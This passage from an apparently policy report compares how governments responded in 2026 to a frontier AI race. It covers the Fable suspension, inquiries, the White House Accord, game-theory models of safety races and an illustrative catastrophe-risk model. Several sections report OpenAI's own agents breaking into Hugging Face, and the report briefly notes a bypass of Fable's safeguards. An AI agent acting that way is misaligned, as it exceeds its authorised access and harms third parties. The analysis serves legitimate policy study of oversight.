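It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded the government. The classifier dealt with the bypass, but it did not stop foreign nationals from using Fable, as the license requirement was meant to do. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had met that concern. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that an official had given a third condition on the day of the suspension, that the models stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take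 a few weeks. Another developer could not have learned from the case what it would have to do to end a suspension.

### From one decision towards a rule

The suspension was discretionary. Officials decided on it after seeing the launch and Amazon's report, and no earlier rule had linked a bypass of this kind to a license requirement. The Commerce Department relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that it had never used before, according to an expert cited by Dawn. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and export regulations do not cover remote access.

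Six days after the suspension, a bipartisan group of four House members sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead it to withdraw the requirement. Under a contingent rule, Anthropic would have known most of the answers before it launched the model.

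Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the decision arbitrary and abrupt in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). He thought it undermined the administration's program for selling American AI abroad. This is one drawback of government discretion, since foreign customers who have seen the government withdraw a model overnight have a reason to buy elsewhere.

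Officials soon described something closer to a rule. One told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release, and that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable. Two weeks later OpenAI said it had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

This was not yet a contingent rule, because developers knew roughly which models the government wanted to review, but not how officials would measure capability or what a model had to do to pass. The threshold came from an unnamed official, so the government could also change it without amending anything. One person familiar with the suspension nevertheless called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would avoid defying the White House.

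The two-developer game shows why one case could have that effect. Suppose a suspension lowers a developer's payoff by 4, and an expected penalty above 3 is enough to make both developers careful. A developer who thought before June that the government had a 10 percent chance of acting would have expected to lose 0.4. If the suspension raised its estimate to 80 percent, it would expect to lose 3.2. The government could have changed the developer's choice without passing a law or suspending anyone else.

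But the penalty in that game is for racing, while a developer could avoid the penalty threatened in June by consulting officials before a launch and still develop models just as fast. The threat could also make developers more guarded. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that the suspension might discourage AI companies from being open with the government, which needs their cooperation to examine models before release.

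### Was Anthropic racing?

There is some evidence that the government was responding to racing. Officials accused Anthropic of carelessness, and one blamed its "recklessness" in dealing with problems in the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic also released Fable soon after holding back Mythos, which is consistent with competitive pressure.

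Anthropic was racing only if a rule that also bound its rivals would have made it slower or more careful, and nobody has shown that it would have. Anthropic says that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, which made the product worse for customers. Anthropic could still have been racing, because better safeguards also allowed it to launch so soon.

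The government acted because officials feared that someone could get around the safeguards and that foreign militaries could use the models. They would have had the same fears if Anthropic had been the only AI company in the world. Competition may have contributed to the release, but it was not the problem the government was trying to solve.

The restrictions also applied to access, so Anthropic could still train a successor while Fable was offline. Its foreign employees could not lawfully use the two models without a license, which may have slowed some research as a side effect. For 18 days, rivals did not have to compete with Anthropic's best models. The suspension could therefore have changed who was ahead without slowing the race.

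A review before release would also miss much of the danger in a race. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face ten days after Fable returned, and the internal model mainly responsible would never have reached the review that officials wanted.

### Inquiries after the summer's break-ins

Although the attack on Hugging Face was a real break-in and the bypass of Fable's safeguards had caused no known harm, the response to the attack was slower and placed no limit on the developer. In early September, about seven weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Such an inquiry can uncover what happened and build support for a law, but OpenAI could keep training its models while it answered questions.

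The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating AI companies. Reuters (September 2026), in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, reported that an official had confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. According to Axios (September 2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so that disclosure did not prompt it, though the timing of the confirmation, after a summer of incidents, makes it look like a response to them.

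Australia's government ordered a review of the Medicare breach in September, partly to find out why its own systems had not detected it. Australia could restrict what OpenAI sold to Australians, but it could do little about how the company developed its models because it had no authority over training runs in the United States.

Several things may explain the contrast with June. The Commerce Department could at least claim that one of its legal powers applied to a product with foreign users, but it is less clear which power would have let it halt an internal evaluation. Officials learned about Fable while customers were still using it, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over by the time OpenAI identified its agents. OpenAI also paused some of its own work in August and September, which may have made an order seem less necessary.

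### The Accord and the refusal to slow down

In September the heads of two leading AI companies called for slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, September 2026). By supporting a slower pace for the whole industry, both men came close to admitting that their companies were racing.

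Trump refused. Within two days he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, Axios, September 2026). Before meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" (*US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, Khaleej Times, 2026). He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI.

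On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with his preferred term for AI. Under the accord, the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but it is not legally binding and does not limit the speed of development.

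The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack and 17 days after Amodei's essay. Its controls and audits are relevant to the summer's incidents, and its outside auditors resemble part of Amodei's proposal, but it left out his proposal to coordinate the pace. Two of the main competitors had publicly asked for a slower pace, so Trump did not need to detect racing from a series of releases. Better monitoring would not have changed his decision, because he objected to what would be lost by slowing down.

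This is consistent with what the administration did in June. The suspension affected one company for less than three weeks, and officials presented it as a way to keep a powerful technology from foreign rivals. A slowdown would have affected the whole industry for much longer and, in Trump's view, helped those rivals. If the government sees a smaller lead over China as a drawback of intervening, it can quickly restrict access to a model and still be unwilling to slow development.

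### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. In the announcement, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Trump presented the force as a follow-up to the accord.

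The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, more than six months after the Hugging Face attack. That gap is about twice as long as Gan's racing labs spend in the most dangerous part of the takeoff.

The force could still shorten the response lag. Under its charter, it is to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to respond better under existing authorities, Cybernews reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. If it limits itself to existing authorities, it won't propose new powers to restrict development. But the June suspension suggests that officials can interpret existing powers very broadly, at least for products with foreign users.

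Clayton's view of the race makes a slowdown less likely. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the United States deal with the other risks. An official who believes this would have reason to stop a developer from losing control of its agents, but much less reason to slow one that was merely moving fast, because he expects speed to help make the country safer.

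### A channel between the United States and China

After the September summit, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next talks would take place in Shenzhen later that month, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

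For the channel to work, each government must first find out about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both would need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Triolo thought an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would fit Triolo's example but might not involve the kind of harm Chan described.

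By 17 November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff their channel for reporting AI accidents or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a well-run channel would not limit how fast either country develops AI. Since it would not cover progress, a country could secretly speed up for months, like the cheating firm in Fudenberg and Koh's game, without having an incident to report.

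### Comparing the cases

The delays in the table run from different starting points because officials learned of each problem in a different way.

| Government action | Trigger | Delay | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Bypass of safeguards and fear of foreign access | Less than a day after Amazon's call, three days after launch | Legally binding on access for 18 days, with no limit on training |
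| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Planned release of a highly capable model | None, because officials acted before the full launch | A request, which OpenAI followed |
| Senate inquiry | Hugging Face attack | About seven weeks after OpenAI traced it | No limit on development |
| FTC inquiry | Unclear, but it began before OpenAI's disclosure | Unknown | No limit on development |
| Australian review | Medicare breach | Less than three weeks after OpenAI's report, about three months after the breach | No limit on development |
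| White House Accord | Probably the summer's incidents and the calls for pacing | Ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Followed the accord | Five days after the accord, with a report due after 120 days | Advisory |
| US–China talks and incident channel | Concern about shared risks | No single starting point | No limit on development |

The Commerce Department took less than a day to act once it had a warning, a power it was willing to use and a single company to deal with. This case shows that governments can move fast enough to affect a frontier developer. It does not show how often a government would act in the same circumstances, because nobody outside the administration knows how many other warnings officials received and set aside.

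It is also unclear how much the June decision depended on who the developer was. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Officials may have been quicker to punish a company they already distrusted. The government restricted OpenAI's model too, two weeks later, which seems to count against this. But OpenAI agreed to a request while Anthropic had refused one, so officials never had to decide whether to force OpenAI. That decision would have been better evidence of whether they treated the two companies alike.

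One administration made most of these decisions within four months, and each affected the next, so they are not independent observations. The table also leaves out any developer that postponed a launch or did more testing because of what happened to Fable.

The cases provide the least evidence about how a government would respond to racing itself. Except for the calls for pacing, officials were reacting to a particular model or to something that had gone wrong. A clearer test would be a case where auditors told a government that several developers had cut their safety testing to keep up with one another, and the government had to decide what to do before any of them had an accident.

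## Fixed and responsive policies compared on the same race

Each government decision of 2026 happened once, so nobody can observe how the same race would have gone under a different policy. With a model, researchers can run the same race several times and change only the policy. The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his co-authors did this in three papers between 2019 and 2021. Together, the papers cover a race without sanctions, one with sanctions for every unsafe developer, and one with sanctions only for developers who broke a promise to be safe.

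### When a race needs regulation

Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* introduced a model in which two developers race towards a prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, at speed s, but runs a risk p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers who finish together share the prize.

In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it. The whole market earns only 4 a round during the race, so almost all of the payoff comes from the prize. Suppose s is 1.5. Two safe developers then get 50 each per round of the race. Two unsafe developers finish a third sooner and would get 75 each per round if disaster never struck. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round before allowing for disaster, and the rival gets almost nothing. The table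 gives the expected values, leaving out the small market income.

| Disaster risk | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | An unsafe developer with a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 67.5 | 135 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

At a risk of 10 percent, both developers are better off if both are unsafe. At 60 percent, they would be better off if both were safe, but each gains by being unsafe whatever the other does. At 90 percent, a developer with a safe rival loses by being unsafe.

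Han and colleagues call these three regions the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. The innovation zone ends where p equals 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent here, because above that risk two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones. The compliance zone begins where p equals 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Above that risk, a safe developer does better on average than an unsafe one when half of their rivals are safe and half are unsafe, and developers in the model copy whoever is doing better. Only the dilemma zone between them needs regulation, because developers there end up unsafe although they would all do better if everyone were safe.

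### Sanctions for every unsafe developer

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers can slow down a rival that has just been unsafe, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Imposing this sanction also slows the safe developer. The sanction targets speed because income from a single round hardly matters in a short race. The results stay the same if unsafe developers also risk losing their income each round.

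Suppose a sanction cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and that of the safe developer imposing it from 1 to 0.7. The safe developer now wins after about 142 rounds, while its rival would have needed 198. Being unsafe no longer wins the race, so unsafe conduct becomes much rarer in the dilemma zone.

But the unsafe developer is just as certain to lose the race when the risk of disaster is low. At a 10 percent risk, a sanction that makes both developers safe leaves each with 50 a round instead of 67.5, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

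A less efficient sanction causes less over-regulation but resolves less of the dilemma. If the sanction reduces both developers' speeds by 1, the safe developer stops and the unsafe one still wins, but more slowly. According to the paper's derivation, sanctioning developers then have the advantage only at risks above about 60 percent, so the dilemma persists between 33 and 60 percent.

The paper also considers rewards, which speed up a safe rival. They avoid over-regulation but usually reduce unsafe conduct less than sanctions do. Han and colleagues therefore favor rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. These rewards would be a poor way to slow the race, because they make careful developers faster and do nothing about the danger from speed itself.

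### Sanctions for broken promises

A regulator that knew which zone a race was in could impose sanctions only in the dilemma zone. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a policy that works without this knowledge. Before the race, developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A developer that breaks the agreement faces a sanction. One that declines can be unsafe without penalty, but in the main version of the model, a rival that was willing to commit will then be unsafe too.

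When the risk is 60 percent, two developers that keep an agreement get 50 each. A developer that declines to commit faces an unsafe rival and gets only 30, so it has a reason to commit. When the risk is 10 percent, declining brings 67.5 and committing brings 50, so developers prefer not to commit. Because developers choose whether to commit, the sanction applies roughly where it is useful.

In the simulations, commitments remove most of the over-regulation caused at low risk by sanctions that are effective and put little burden on whoever imposes them. At a risk of 60 percent, commitments also make unsafe conduct rarer than sanctions alone do, at most sanction strengths. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanction. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) maps the three policies side by side, and commitments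 come closest to safety in the dilemma zone and freedom in the innovation zone.

If sanctions are inefficient, some developers make a commitment and then break it, so Han and colleagues conclude that a voluntary system needs enforcement by rivals or an institution. The White House Accord relies on voluntary commitments and has no penalties for breaking them.

### What the result depends on

These findings apply to a short race between two developers. In a long race, income along the way matters more than the prize, and the zones change. With more developers, the compliance zone disappears, so without regulation even a very high risk no longer keeps developers acting safely. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, notes that most assume the winner takes all. AI companies might avoid that outcome by sharing safety tests or profits.

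The assumption about who suffers matters more for catastrophic risk. In the main model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues get the same results when the harm spreads to the other racers, but the innovation zone still depends only on what the developers gain. At a risk of 10 percent, two unsafe developers together gain 35 more a round than two safe ones. If their conduct imposed an expected loss of more than 35 a round on the public, society would want both to be safe, but both would still decline to commit and nobody could sanction them.

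Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, recommends letting companies decline safety agreements without repercussions. That is sensible where a careless company mainly harms itself, but it would be a bad rule where the company endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

The model also assumes that developers respond to risk, which they do by copying those who succeed over many races. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some reason to doubt this assumption. At its speed advantage of 1.5, the formulas above put a maximum risk of 60 percent in the dilemma zone and 90 percent in the compliance zone, yet participants acted unsafely almost equally often at both. Companies racing towards the most capable AI may have even less chance to learn, because a catastrophe could kill everyone and leave no successful developers to copy.

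In all three papers, any sanction follows promptly and the institution, if there is one, never hesitates. The papers therefore show whom to sanction, but not what happens if a government sets the wrong limit, acts late or does nothing.

### The same race under a cap and under a pause

This example is the report's own, and its numbers are illustrative. Developers move at speed 1 whenever the government allows it, gaining one unit of capability a month. Their capability starts at Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, which rises by 0.5 units a month. Each unit of capability above the threshold adds 1 percent a month to the hazard rate. The race lasts 60 months.

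The risk depends on how far developers are above the threshold and for how long. A fixed cap of 0.6 lets them pull ahead of the threshold by 0.1 units a month, so over 60 months the gap grows steadily from 0 to 6 units and averages 3. At 1 percent a month per unit, the average hazard is 3 percent a month, and the cumulative hazard is 1.8. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^−1.8, or about 83 percent. There is no risk under a cap of 0.5, which keeps developers exactly at the threshold, or a cap of 0.4, which keeps them below it.

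Suppose the government sets no cap but orders a pause L months after developers cross the threshold, where L is the response lag, and lifts it when safety catches up. If L is 6, developers gain 6 units in six months while the threshold rises by 3, which leaves them 3 units above it. The threshold takes another six months to close the gap. This 12-month cycle happens five times, so developers advance for 30 months and gain 30 units. The gap averages 1.5 units, which gives a total hazard of 0.9 and a risk of about 59 percent.

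If the lag L is one month, the gap never exceeds half a unit and averages a quarter of a unit. The total hazard is then 0.15, which gives a risk of about 14 percent. Each extra month of lag adds about 0.15 to the total hazard.

| Policy | Progress if no catastrophe occurs | Largest gap above the threshold | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 60 units | 30 units | 9 | Over 99% |
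| Fixed cap of 0.6 | 36 units | 6 units | 1.8 | 83% |
| Fixed cap of 0.5 | 30 units | None | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed cap of 0.4 | 24 units | None | 0 | 0% |
| Pause after 6 months | 30 units | 3 units | 0.9 | 59% |
| Pause after 1 month | 30 units | 0.5 units | 0.15 | 14% |

The correct cap is better than either pause, since it allows the same progress without any risk. A government could choose it only if it knew beforehand how fast safety would improve. If it guesses too low, it gives up progress, and if it guesses too high, the danger builds up for as long as the cap stays in place. A government that reacts does not need this forecast, but it must act quickly.

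The next table shows what happens if the government has chosen a cap of 0.5 and safety advances at a different speed. Each cell gives the probability of catastrophe, then the progress if no catastrophe occurs.

| Monthly rise in the safety threshold | Fixed cap of 0.5 | Pause after 1 month | Pause after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units | 83%, 30 units | 16%, 24 units | 66%, 24 units |
| 0.5 units | 0%, 30 units | 14%, 30 units | 59%, 30 units |
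| 0.6 units | 0%, 30 units | 11%, 36 units | 51%, 36 units |

When safety progress falls short, the ideal cap performs very badly, but the result of a prompt pause barely changes because the pause lasts longer when safety advances more slowly. Even a late pause does better than the cap in this case, though the risk is still high at 66 percent.

A contingent rule could tie the cap to the regulator's latest measurement of the threshold, much as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit follows the evidence. The rule would match the ideal cap if the measurements were right. If they were always one unit too high, developers would move one unit above the threshold and stay there, with a risk of about 45 percent. That error is serious, but the gap would not keep growing as it does under a cap of 0.6.

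The government can also combine a cap with a pause. With a cap of 0.6 and a six-month lag, developers are 0.6 units above the threshold when the pause begins, and safety catches up in just over a month. The combination lowers the risk to about 16 percent, while either policy alone would leave it above 50 percent. The cap limits how much danger builds up before the government reacts, and the pause stops the cap's error from accumulating.

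### Developers who expect the pause

So far developers have moved at full speed until the government stopped them. If they expect every pause, they have less reason to race, because racing and pausing brings them the same 30 units as moving steadily at 0.5. If they slow to 0.75 whenever they are above the threshold, then with a six-month lag the gap peaks at 1.5 units instead of 3, and the risk falls from 59 to 36 percent. If they slow to 0.5, they stay at the threshold, and the government never has to order a pause.

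Expecting a pause may not be enough to deter a developer from racing, because racing still gives it a temporary lead. How long that lead lasts depends on which developers the government pauses. Suppose one developer races for six months and reaches 6 units, while its rival keeps to the threshold and reaches 3. If the government pauses only the first developer, the rival catches up in another six months. If it pauses both, the first developer keeps its 3-unit lead until the pause ends, and the rival is behind because it kept to the threshold.

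### Developers who hide progress

If developers instead hide what they have built for four months after crossing the threshold, a government that would have acted after one month acts after five, and the risk rises from 14 to 53 percent. With the six-month lag, the risk rises from 59 to 78 percent. Concealment therefore raises the risk more when the government would otherwise act quickly.

A fixed cap has the same problem. If developers report a speed of 0.5 but actually move at 0.6, the correct cap has the same 83 percent risk as the wrong one. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies respond to stricter rules by replacing the regulated practices with similar, less visible ones. A contingent rule is vulnerable too. If developers always hid one unit of capability, the risk would be 45 percent, the same as with the one-unit measurement error.

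### A government that sometimes does not act

Occasional hesitation matters little if the government soon gets another chance. If a government that usually acts after one month misses one pause and orders it a month later, the risk rises only from 14 to 15 percent.

A long refusal to act is much worse. If the same government waits an extra year the first time developers cross the threshold, the gap reaches 6.5 units and safety takes 13 months to catch up. The risk is then about 61 percent, even if the government acts promptly for the rest of the period. If there is a one-in-five chance that the government never acts, the overall risk is about 31 percent. Refusals are likely to persist because the same officials, with the same views about foreign rivals, often make several decisions in a row.

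One advantage of a cap is that it stays in force if the government does nothing, whereas developers keep racing until the government orders a discretionary pause. The government can still repeal a cap, but it has to decide to do so. If it repeals the correct cap after four years, a year of racing raises the risk from zero to about 30 percent.

### Choosing between the three kinds of policy

The example leaves out lobbying and law, which also affect the choice of policy. A company that wants a weak fixed cap has to influence the legislators who write or amend it. If it gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, the mistake can last for years. Discretion gives companies more occasions to apply pressure and officials more occasions to favor or punish a particular company, though a bad decision in one case need not bind the next. Under a contingent rule, companies instead direct their pressure at the tests and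 the people who run them.

Legal predictability matters most for long projects, such as a training run that takes a year.

| | Fixed policy | Contingent rule | Discretionary intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information needed** | A forecast of safety progress, and checks that developers comply | Regular, reliable measurements of capability and danger | Early warning of dangerous conduct, and enough evidence to justify acting |
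| **Cost of error** | Lost progress if the limit is too strict; danger that grows over time if it is too loose | Lasts until someone corrects the measurement or the formula | Danger that builds during each delay, and fastest when the government refuses to act |
| **Effect on incentives** | Removes the gain from racing if developers cannot evade or repeal the limit | Rewards real safety progress, but also rewards manipulation of the tests | Restrains developers only if they expect action; rewards secrecy |
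| **Exposure to capture** | Greatest when legislators write or amend the law | Greatest in the choice of tests and assessors | Present in every decision |
| **Legal predictability** | High while the law stands | Fairly high if the government publishes the formula and the measurements | Low |
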